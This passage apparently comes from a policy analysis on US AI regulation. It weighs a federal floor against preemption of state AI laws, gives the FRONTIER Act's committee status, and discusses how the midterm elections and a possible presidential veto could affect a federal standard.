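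Developers would still face different rules in different states, so a federal floor would save them less than a single standard would. Somebody would also have to decide which state rules are stricter than the federal ones, which is hard if a state has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Congress could settle this by requiring a separate comparison for each duty and naming an authority to make it. Because there is so little evidence about which rules work, such a floor is safer than a permanent ceiling.

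The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. Trump, who has consistently pressed for preemption, could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
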